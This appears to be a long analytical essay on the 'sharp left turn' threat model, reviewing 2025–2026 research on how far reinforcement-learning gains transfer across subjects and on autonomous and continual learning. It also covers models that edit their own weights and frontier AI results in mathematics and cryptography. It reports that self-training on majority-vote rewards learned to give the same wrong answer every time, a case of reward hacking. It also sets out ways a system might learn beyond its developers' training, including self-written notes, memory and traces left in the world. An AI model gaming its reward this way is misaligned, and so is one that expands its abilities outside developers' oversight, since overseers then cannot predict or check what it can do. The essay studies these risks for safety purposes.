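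Law, medicine and finance are further from maths. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. The change in untrained subjects ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with a small model and 40,000 problems per subject. Maths practice helped with programming, but neither maths nor programming practice helped with the group of tests covering law, medicine and finance. Oddly, a copy that practised on questions from less mathematical subjects got better at maths and worse at questions like those it had practised. The researchers think less structured reasoning includes the skills maths needs. But the small model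 had already learned from a much stronger reasoning model, so further practice of almost any kind may have brought out maths skills it already had.

The studies disagree on whether practice in other subjects helps with maths. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the accuracy that training guarantees, which is usually lower than the measured score. Maths practice raised the guaranteed accuracy on general reasoning by 26 points. But practice in other subjects had no effect on maths or made it worse, whereas Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that it helped.

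### Agents in unfamiliar environments

DeepMind studied transfer in games before most of this work on language models. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space that can produce a vast number of worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained several generations of agents there, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small share of the games held back for testing, and people couldn't win those either. AdA, DeepMind's 2023 successor project, produced an agent that worked out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as people, without any change to its parameters. In both projects, however, the test tasks took place in the same kind of world as the training tasks.

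Language-model agents can move between more varied environments, but narrow training can make them less flexible. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents trained in one setting, such as household chores, online shopping or a box-pushing puzzle, improved in that setting but often got worse in the others.

More varied practice seems to help. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 game tasks. It solved 63 percent of the problems in a separate collection of puzzles, more than the original model or versions trained on maths or programming. That collection includes many small games and logic problems, so it is closer to the training tasks than law is to maths. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), agents that operate a computer by typing commands practised only debugging and system tasks,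 but also improved in other areas of computing.

The strongest results come from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks from their employer, the data company Surge AI. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one set of projects that can take many hours, far longer than anything in its training, it went from completing one out of 20 to five.

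All six benchmarks test computer work, but what the model learned may apply more widely. On one of them, the original model's typical failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. The model tended to forget a requirement, break something that already worked, or check only the cases it had thought of. After training, it avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned how to finish a job rather than new facts about programming. In earlier work, the same group trained a model on office tasks that involved no programming, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

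Good working habits, such as rereading the instructions, are plausibly part of any general method, because accountants and programmers both need them. They also make a model much more useful when it already knows nearly enough, but they can't replace missing knowledge. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more modest example. A model that learned to look things up while doing maths improved by about two points on two tests outside maths, but got worse at carrying out procedures.

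### Whether different models come to see the world alike

Researchers can also look for shared structure inside networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations (the lists of numbers they use to encode inputs) become more similar, even if one network learns from text and another from images. They suggested that this happens because the networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Such convergence would support the idea that the world has structure that any good learner will find.

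Two networks use different coordinates, so researchers can't compare the numbers directly. One method is to give both networks the same thousand items and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If both place "violin" near "cello" and "orchestra", their representations are similar in that respect.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found a problem with such comparisons. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger networks usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while two with 48 give 2,304. If one pair in a thousand scored highly by luck, independently of the others, the chance of at least one lucky match would be 13 percent for the small networks and 90 percent for the large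 ones.

Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity chance would produce and corrected for it. Larger models still matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but most of the trend towards overall similarity disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the distances between neighbours didn't converge in the same way. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the best match over many layers. Whether models converge overall therefore remains an open question.

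Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on the target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A more modest explanation is that the models learn the same statistics from similar data.

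Even complete convergence wouldn't make a model a general problem-solver. A representation puts related things close together, but the model also needs procedures that use it. Similarly, two taxi drivers with identical maps can differ greatly in how well they plan a route. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. It compares this with mammals, whose early visual systems are similar across species even though the species plan and act very differently.

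The hypothesis is also about different models on the same material, whereas claim 1 is about one model across different subjects. Even if every model had the same representation of chemistry and the same representation of law, each could still solve problems in the two subjects with separate methods.

### New skill or existing skill

Transfer between subjects is hard to interpret, mainly because language models have already read about most subjects. If practising maths improves a model's programming, the practice may have taught it something general or led it to use programming skills it already had. The model may also be recalling solutions it saw in pretraining.

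One way to look for existing skill is to let the original model try a problem many times. If it succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. If training then raises its success rate to 30 percent, the model has become much more reliable at solving a problem it could already sometimes solve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On one maths competition, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems it solved on the first attempt from 16 to 33 percent, but lowered the share it solved at least once from 90 to 83 percent. This suggests that training made the model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it could solve. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 4 to 10 percent, and the share solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 percent.

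The BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model learned anything new either. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 500, its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10 to 87 percent, even though it could already solve the problem before training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found that 13 percent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the original model. But if the original used a strategy in 5 percent of its attempts, there would still be a 44 percent chance that none of those 16 attempts used it.

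Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling all of the model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, but only a small number of two-step problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used long and short problems from both settings.

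When the second setting made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it, even though half of the later practice took place there. At 1 percent, they succeeded even on 20-step problems. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million tokens, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen that much text about most school subjects. Apparent transfer in such a model could therefore depend on its pretraining data.

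Another of their experiments shows that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing skill. They took models that had seen only problems of up to 10 steps and used reinforcement learning to train them on problems of 11 to 14 steps. The models then got better at problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the original model could almost never solve even in 128 attempts. This is real generalization, though the longer problems used the same operations as the shorter ones.

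*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only when the model already had the separate skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds that having them isn't always enough. Some small models could perform every step of a task but never produced a complete solution, so training had nothing to reward and they didn't improve. After a modest amount of direct teaching on combining the steps, they improved substantially. A model in an unfamiliar field could get stuck in the same way.

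### An experiment that could separate them

In a better test, researchers would train two copies of a model from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with all genetics removed. They would then give both copies the same reinforcement learning on maths and test them on genetics before and after. The prompt would include a short textbook to supply the facts, so that the test measured reasoning more than memory. Further copies would practise only the answer format, on very easy questions, to show how much of any gain came from learning the format.

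Some invented scores show how to read the result:

| Model | Before | After format practice | After maths practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has read about genetics | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Has not, and maths only brings out existing skill | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Has not, and maths teaches a general skill | 15% | 25% | 35% |

The first row alone couldn't settle the question, because a model that has read about genetics would improve in either case. To test claim 1a as well, researchers would need to remove several unrelated fields.

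This is an easier test than the one a commenter proposed to Ruthenis, in which an AI would have to invent a missing science. It would still be expensive because it requires pretraining a large model at least twice. Removing a field completely is also difficult. Genetics, for example, appears in farming manuals, medical advice and crime novels. It is much cheaper to use benchmarks that appeared after the researchers had collected their training tasks, as Mehta and colleagues did for four of their six. Those tasks are then unlikely to have revealed the answers, but the model may still have practised the same kind of task many times.

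## Learning that continues after training

In the transfer experiments, researchers trained a model, stopped, and then tested it. A system that kept learning while people used it could take up subjects its developers never chose, and they would be able to infer less and less about its abilities from its original training distribution. Such a system could study law directly, so this route to a sharp left turn doesn't require practice in maths to make it better at law.

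"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model," by researchers at DeepMind, lists several ways a system might learn faster than gradient descent teaches it. The system might write documents for its own later use, or search for prompts that make it work better. If developers gave it a memory, its knowledge might grow past some critical point. Training might also produce a general learning method inside the network, as happened on a small scale with the transformer that learned to label scrambled digits. The researchers add that withholding memory might not prevent such learning, because a system's outputs change the world and its later inputs carry traces of those changes. For example, a model with no memory might edit a company's internal wiki in March and read the same page in April.

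### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes calls this autonomous learning, in which a system improves by producing, judging and keeping its own ideas, without new training data from people. His example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. Nobody gives them any data, but they come out knowing more mathematics.

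Byrnes thinks this takes three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on top of them. Evolution has all three, since mutations produce variety, survival selects among them, and later mutations build on earlier successes. In science, people propose ideas, drop the wrong ones, and teach the rest to the next generation. An AI that only generates ideas can still be useful if a person does the selecting, but Byrnes expects nonsense to pile up without that person. He thinks an AI with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

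Byrnes sees the sharp left turn as the change from AI without this kind of open-ended learning to AI with it. He distinguishes this from AI designing better AI, since people built civilization without redesigning their brains. Language models have improved mainly because people gave them more data, bigger networks and better training.

A learner can select ideas using outside evidence, such as an experiment or the result of a game, or using what Byrnes calls discernment, which means judging whether an idea makes sense and fits what the learner already knows. Natural selection uses only outside evidence. Mathematicians built almost all of mathematics by discernment, because software that checks proofs came very late. Most research mixes the two. The difference matters for AI because software can perfectly check formal proofs and the results of chess games, but not work in fields such as law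 and business.

Byrnes sees some truth in the objection that people haven't made much progress in those fields either, but thinks it is far too strong. He also points out that evidence helps a community settle its arguments. A few people with good judgment may work out an answer from hints, then collect plainer evidence to convince everyone else. Bad ideas can last indefinitely in fields where they can't collect such evidence.

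### How good the judge has to be

In his exchange with Byrnes, Pope said that to teach itself a subject, a system must be better at telling its good answers from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many answers, score them and train on the best. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 works is quick.

Suppose a system generates 100 ideas, of which 10 are true. If its judge accepts 80 percent of the true ideas and 5 percent of the false ones, the system keeps 8 true ideas and 4.5 false ones on average, so 64 percent of the ideas it keeps are true. If the judge instead accepts 90 percent of the true ideas and 1 percent of the false ones, the system keeps 9 true ideas and 0.9 false ones on average, and the share that is true rises to 91 percent.

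This difference grows when later ideas build on earlier ones. Suppose each new idea relies on two ideas from the previous round's stock. If either is false, the new idea is false too; otherwise it has the usual one-in-ten chance of being true.

| Round | Stock that is true, weaker judge | Stock that is true, stronger judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 91% |
| 2 | 41% | 89% |
| 3 | 21% | 89% |
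| 4 | 7% | 88% |
| 5 | under 1% | 88% |

The weaker judge is just as accurate in round 5 as in round 1, but by then hardly any of the ideas it judges are true. With the stronger judge, the share of true ideas in the stock settles at about 88 percent, and the system can keep building on it.

There is a threshold between these two judges. If a judge accepts 80 percent of true ideas and 2 percent of false ones, the stock settles at about 59 percent true, but if it accepts 3 percent of false ones, the true share falls towards zero. Judgment could therefore improve steadily for years while every attempt at open-ended learning collapsed, until a small further improvement made such learning work. The model exaggerates the effect of errors, though, because a real theory often survives a mistake in one of its sources.

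The system could also recheck the ideas it has accepted. If the weaker judge's new mistakes were independent of its old ones, a second check would raise the share of true ideas among those accepted in the first round from 64 to 97 percent. But a model that accepted a false idea once will probably accept it again. Outside evidence is valuable partly because its errors differ from those of the system's own judgment.

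Byrnes thinks Pope's account leaves out that the judge can improve. People who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even without outside feedback on whether they are right. A system that improved this way could start with a judge like the weaker one and still cross the threshold, provided its judgment improved before it accumulated too many false ideas.

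### Training against an automatic check

AlphaZero's self-play shows how much a system can improve when its results are scored perfectly. To choose a move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, using a network's predictions to decide which ones to explore. The search usually found a better move than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search chose and the eventual winner.

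After about four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. After nine hours, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. The learning was less sudden than those hours make it seem, because AlphaZero used thousands of specialized chips to play about 44 million training games in that time.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University applied the idea to a language model in *Absolute Zero* (2025). The model set itself small programming puzzles. It had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted some examples. A Python interpreter checked the answers by running the code. The model also earned a reward for setting useful puzzles. Puzzles it always solved or never solved earned nothing, and the rest earned the share of attempts that failed, so a puzzle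 it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75.

A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way improved from 57 to 62 percent on programming tests. Its average on six maths tests rose from 24 to 39 percent, though none of the puzzles were maths problems. So a system can choose its own exercises and improve at tasks they don't include. But pretraining had already included a great deal of mathematics, and some of the gain may come from using existing skill more reliably. The interpreter can also check only code.

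### What happens without one

Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tried training a model without the outside judge in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). The model answered each maths problem many times, and they rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. If six of ten attempts gave 12, training treated 12 as correct.

At first this worked almost as well as training with the real answers, because the most common answer was usually right. But a model can also earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and with longer training it learned to do that. In a 2023 comment on Pope's essay, Byrnes had predicted that broadly this kind of self-training would quickly go wrong if run in an endless loop. This experiment supports his prediction, at least when answers are judged by a method as crude as a majority vote.

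Results are worse when a model learns from its own outputs without any selection among them. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails.

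Rare material disappears first. Suppose a word appears on average once in every 10,000 words, and each generation learns from a sample of 10,000 words. The sample has a 37 percent chance of not including the word, and a later generation can't relearn it from text that lacks it. Keeping 10 percent of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the damage also stays limited if developers add each generation's output to the older data instead of replacing it. In their simplest mathematical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level if the data accumulate. Accumulating data avoids collapse but doesn't give the system new knowledge, because these systems kept their bad outputs along with their good ones.

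### Models that write their own updates

A system that has selected a good idea must also retain it. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT studied this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), which introduced a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, such as a list of things the passage implies, and then trains on them. The researchers then asked the model questions about the passage without showing it the text.

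The model answered 33 percent of questions correctly before studying a passage, and hardly more after training on it. Training on its own notes as well raised the score to 40 percent. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to write better notes, which raised the score to 47 percent, slightly above the result with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The notes were scored using prepared questions about each passage, so the judgment still came from outside the model.

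When the model was trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got worse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters store many things, and an update that improves one can damage others. So although SEAL could generate useful lessons and select among them, it couldn't accumulate many.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own parameters, or weights, without gradient descent. The model received its graded answers to practice maths problems, examined its internal activity, and wrote code to change itself. It could test an edit by answering problems with and without the edit. Before each final decision, the researchers' software also tested the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't use.

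The model submitted an edit in three of eight such sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The original model had often run out of space before finishing an answer, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added the same amount to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and afterward fewer answers ran out of space. The model had mostly become better at finishing its answers, rather than gaining new mathematical knowledge.

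Every session also started from the original weights, so each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The rising scores therefore don't show that improvements compounded.

The comparison with smaller models is the result most relevant to thresholds. A model with 2 billion parameters made no edit. One with 4 billion made edits that damaged it in every test, then withdrew them, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its score from 47.5 percent to zero. Both had added random noise to their weights and kept guessing when tests went badly. The largest model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and used the difference to choose an edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but they tried only four sizes, and the smaller models had very few sessions.

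### Memory outside the network

Most AI systems in use learn without changing their weights. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), this is because changing weights requires training equipment and new evaluation and safety testing, and risks making the system forget what it had learned. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers the retesting more important than computing time. Customers' tests and safety reviews all apply to one exact set of weights, so an update makes them out of date.

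*Learning on the Job* describes a system that turns feedback into short written lessons and looks them up when they become relevant. In one experiment, showing the system the correct solution after each failure raised its success rate from 25 to 40 percent.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each system with and without its earlier experience, because a strong model can score well without having learned anything from that experience. It then divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent.

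One of their six task types uses a database with deliberately obscure labels, where some tables store prices in cents and others in dollars. The system answers 40 questions about it, and halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats. A system that learns should need fewer searches over time and should also notice when its old knowledge is no longer true.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, achieved 25.4 percent of the possible gain across all the tasks. The same model achieved 18.2 percent with a notepad it had to maintain itself. A system that kept a playbook of lessons cost the most to run and achieved only 8.6 percent. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In Byrnes's terms, they could accumulate ideas but were bad at selecting them.

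*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer systems on 120 professional jobs, each with five levels that build on one another. In October 2026 the best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished 23.3 percent of the jobs. Long sequences of work therefore remain difficult, but the scores don't separate learning during the test from ability the model already had.

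In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning from records in the prompt with learning through weight changes. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Records of past attempts raised its average success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent, and adding reinforcement learning raised it only to 51.6 percent.

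The records made the model familiar with its environment, so it looked fewer things up, but it also often skipped checks that the current task needed. Reinforcement learning restored some of these checks.

On other tasks, changing a model's weights can work better than learning in the prompt. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that weight changes carried over better to later tasks and caused less forgetting. They used only one task, which was designed to be adversarial, so neither method is clearly better in general.

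Models also differ in how well they use their notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* found that the open model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. The essay predicted that this kind of memory would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

### Whether notes are enough

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 post, Byrnes argues that notes can't do everything that changes to a model's weights can do. If they could, a model with a good enough memory might learn without limit while its network stayed fixed. He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions whose answers aren't in the books.

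His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information within a pass flows only from earlier layers to later ones. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through all these concepts again each time it produced a token, and its own notes would be as unfamiliar as the textbooks. A person who studied for several weeks would change her brain as she went, so a sentence that was gibberish at first would eventually make sense.

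A commenter replied that the model could write notes suited to its own needs. Once it had worked out a simple description of a matrix, its early layers could use that description directly, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write such descriptions. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain simple descriptions. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as new as linear algebra would be to this model, since existing concepts still allow many easy improvements in the field.

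Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment. The results of Mirtaheri and colleagues don't settle the question, because learning where a database stores its prices is much easier than learning many new concepts that build on one another. Byrnes's argument applies only to learning through notes. Another reader pointed to a method from Sakana AI, published in February 2026, in which a second network turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his post that language models can't reach superintelligence.

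### Learning in products

Improvement across a long series of tasks is usually called continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

Products have moved toward learning after training. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex follow preset procedures for storing memories and reusable skills, with some choice about what to keep. It places this at the lowest of five levels of learning, with early signs of the second. At the third level, an agent would adapt how it learns to unfamiliar fields without people giving it a new procedure, and at the fifth it would choose its own research problems.

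Some companies also change the weights. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes Trajectory, a company that retrains models on their failures in use. For one customer, which makes customer-service agents, Trajectory records cases such as an agent passing a simple return to a human, then trains a new version as often as every week. This is fast for model development, but people still decide what counts as a failure and run the training.

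AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), based on a talk by Ronak Malde, discusses self-distillation, in which a model given a hint or feedback is used to train a copy without it. The copy gets detailed feedback on every word instead of a single assessment at the end. But on long tasks that use software tools many times, the training can diverge and hints can leak into what the copy learns.

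### Would it be sudden?

Pope thinks that skill in a new field usually requires new data from that field. Gathering data takes time and equipment, which suggests that people could watch such learning happen.

Another commenter on Pope's essay calculated how much slow experiments could limit a fast-thinking AI. Suppose a person takes a week to design an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75 percent chance. If each experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI achieves only about twice as many successes per day as the person. The delay would matter much less in mathematics, or in software that takes seconds to run.

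Byrnes replies that outside evidence is necessary, but the bottleneck is judgment. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they know what to measure and what the results mean. Often the data are already in published papers, but nobody has analysed them well. He says this happens all the time in his own neuroscience work.

I think this is a good answer to the idea that people could follow an AI's progress by counting its experiments, because a system that made discoveries from old papers would leave far fewer experiments to count. But the reply doesn't show that judgment would improve suddenly, and gradual improvement would have a sudden effect only if there were something like the threshold in the worked example.

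Another objection is that autonomous learning matters only when data are scarce. A commenter on Pope's essay argued that if a system needed five times as much computing power to learn from its own activity as from human text, developers would use more human text. If the text ran out, they would probably find a reasonably efficient substitute, and the commenter saw no particular reason to expect a bigger jump from that substitute than from any other advance in algorithms.

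Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine spending a week trying to think of a good AI experiment, either by reading randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word or by following promising leads, stopping to think and rereading the confusing parts. A person would obviously learn far more the second way, so autonomous learning might be more efficient even with unlimited text. The commenter agreed that people learn much more efficiently than neural networks, and that a system would improve extremely fast if it suddenly matched people's efficiency while keeping its larger memory. But the commenter expected developers to close the gap in steps.

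Some of what Byrnes wrote in January 2025 about the limits of AI is out of date. He wrote that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but it has since done so. He also said that human mathematicians had done things without proof-checking software that AI couldn't. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. That answers part of his point, but people have also built whole branches of mathematics without such software.

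He also wrote that models could accumulate knowledge only in training or within a context window, the limited amount of text that a model can use at once. That no longer describes what AI systems can store, because some products now have lasting memory. His underlying point, that models don't select ideas in a way that accumulates, has held up better. Agents in *Continual Learning Bench* kept beliefs that feedback had contradicted, SEAL forgot old passages as it learned new ones, and the model that edited its own weights started afresh each time.

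Flybridge's *The Continual Learning Opportunity* reports an Anthropic test of models' judgment, in which they chose the next step in a real experiment. In November 2025 the best model picked a better step than the person had in 51 percent of cases, and by April 2026 the figure had risen to 64 percent. Anthropic trained new models between those dates, so the rise shows that newer models have better judgment, not that a model improved its own judgment through use.

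## What frontier systems have shown

Outsiders can't retrain the leading AI systems and seldom know in detail what the companies trained them on. But these systems have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They are therefore the most direct test of claim 1, that capabilities generalize far, and of the optional claims that different domains improve together (1a) and that the change comes as a discrete jump (1b).

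### New mathematics and broken codes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

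Claude can't have learned this proof in training, because nobody had one. The result is therefore far beyond the training data in difficulty, but claim 1 is about domains for which nobody optimized the system, and developers have deliberately trained models on mathematics, partly because software can check the answers. Alpöge also guided Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his account, he began with an easier version of the problem and then directed Claude towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

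People understand an earlier, weaker result better. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which implies most of the consequences of the full hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains that the system instead found hidden connections between old ones. Some of those concepts came from recent work by the number theorists who later unpacked the proof. This fits Ruthenis's suggestion that existing knowledge already implies many undiscovered results. It also shows that a system can reach some of them without the ability to build new concepts out of its own earlier ones, which Ruthenis considers the mark of general intelligence.

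Another of OpenAI's results contradicted what many experts believed. The ordinary way to multiply two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to 2.371. Many researchers expected the limit to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, with the exponent formalized in Lean. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method and 100 million if the exponent were 2.

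Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how the proof rules out any faster method. The argument is that if a faster method existed, it could be used to compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the compression would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI's system can't have reached this conclusion by repeating the consensus. Human mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the other half of the result, that 9/4 is achievable.

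The cryptographic findings are harder to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the work resembles the models' training. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on certain problems in lattice cryptography, along with proofs that Lean can check. Codebreaking draws heavily on mathematics and programming, so these results are fairly close to subjects the models were trained on.

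In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic reported that its new model could find serious flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

This is real generalization, but to a closely related skill. A programmer who can find and repair a flaw already knows most of what an attacker needs. This generalization is more like Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars than like a chimpanzee-like brain that turns out to be able to build reactors.

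The record therefore supports a weaker form of claim 1, in which models can solve problems much harder than those they trained on and generalize moderately to new subjects. The full claim is also getting harder to test, because developers are adding training tasks from law, medicine, finance and office work, leaving fewer subjects for which nobody has optimized the models.

### Whether abilities rise together

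Models that do well on one test mostly do well on others, as they would if one general method lay behind all their skills. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of open models on standard benchmarks and found that a single number per model captured nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found a general factor and a smaller one that it called "Claudiness", because Claude models did well as agents but worse at mathematics and images.

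These correlations are weaker evidence for a common method than they seem. A larger model usually gets more training on every subject, so its scores would rise together even if each skill relied on a separate mechanism. Similarly, rich countries have better roads and better hospitals than poor ones because they spend more on both.

A better test is to see what happens to other skills when developers concentrate on a few, as they did from 2024, when they began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Progress accelerated on three of them at about the time these models appeared, but all three mainly measure mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools,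 conditions that developers had not focused on in training.

That counts against claim 1a, because WeirdML is itself a programming test and should have been among the first to benefit if reasoning training improved one general method. But the evidence is limited, since WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect.

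Performance is also uneven within a single profession. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

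The gap between those two kinds of task is large compared with the rate of progress. The rise from 23 to 46 percent took seven months and multiplied the odds of success by about 2.8. A rise from 25 to 79 percent would multiply them by about 11, which would take about 16 months at the same rate. An AI researcher who was excellent at one kind of task would seldom be more than a year behind at the other.

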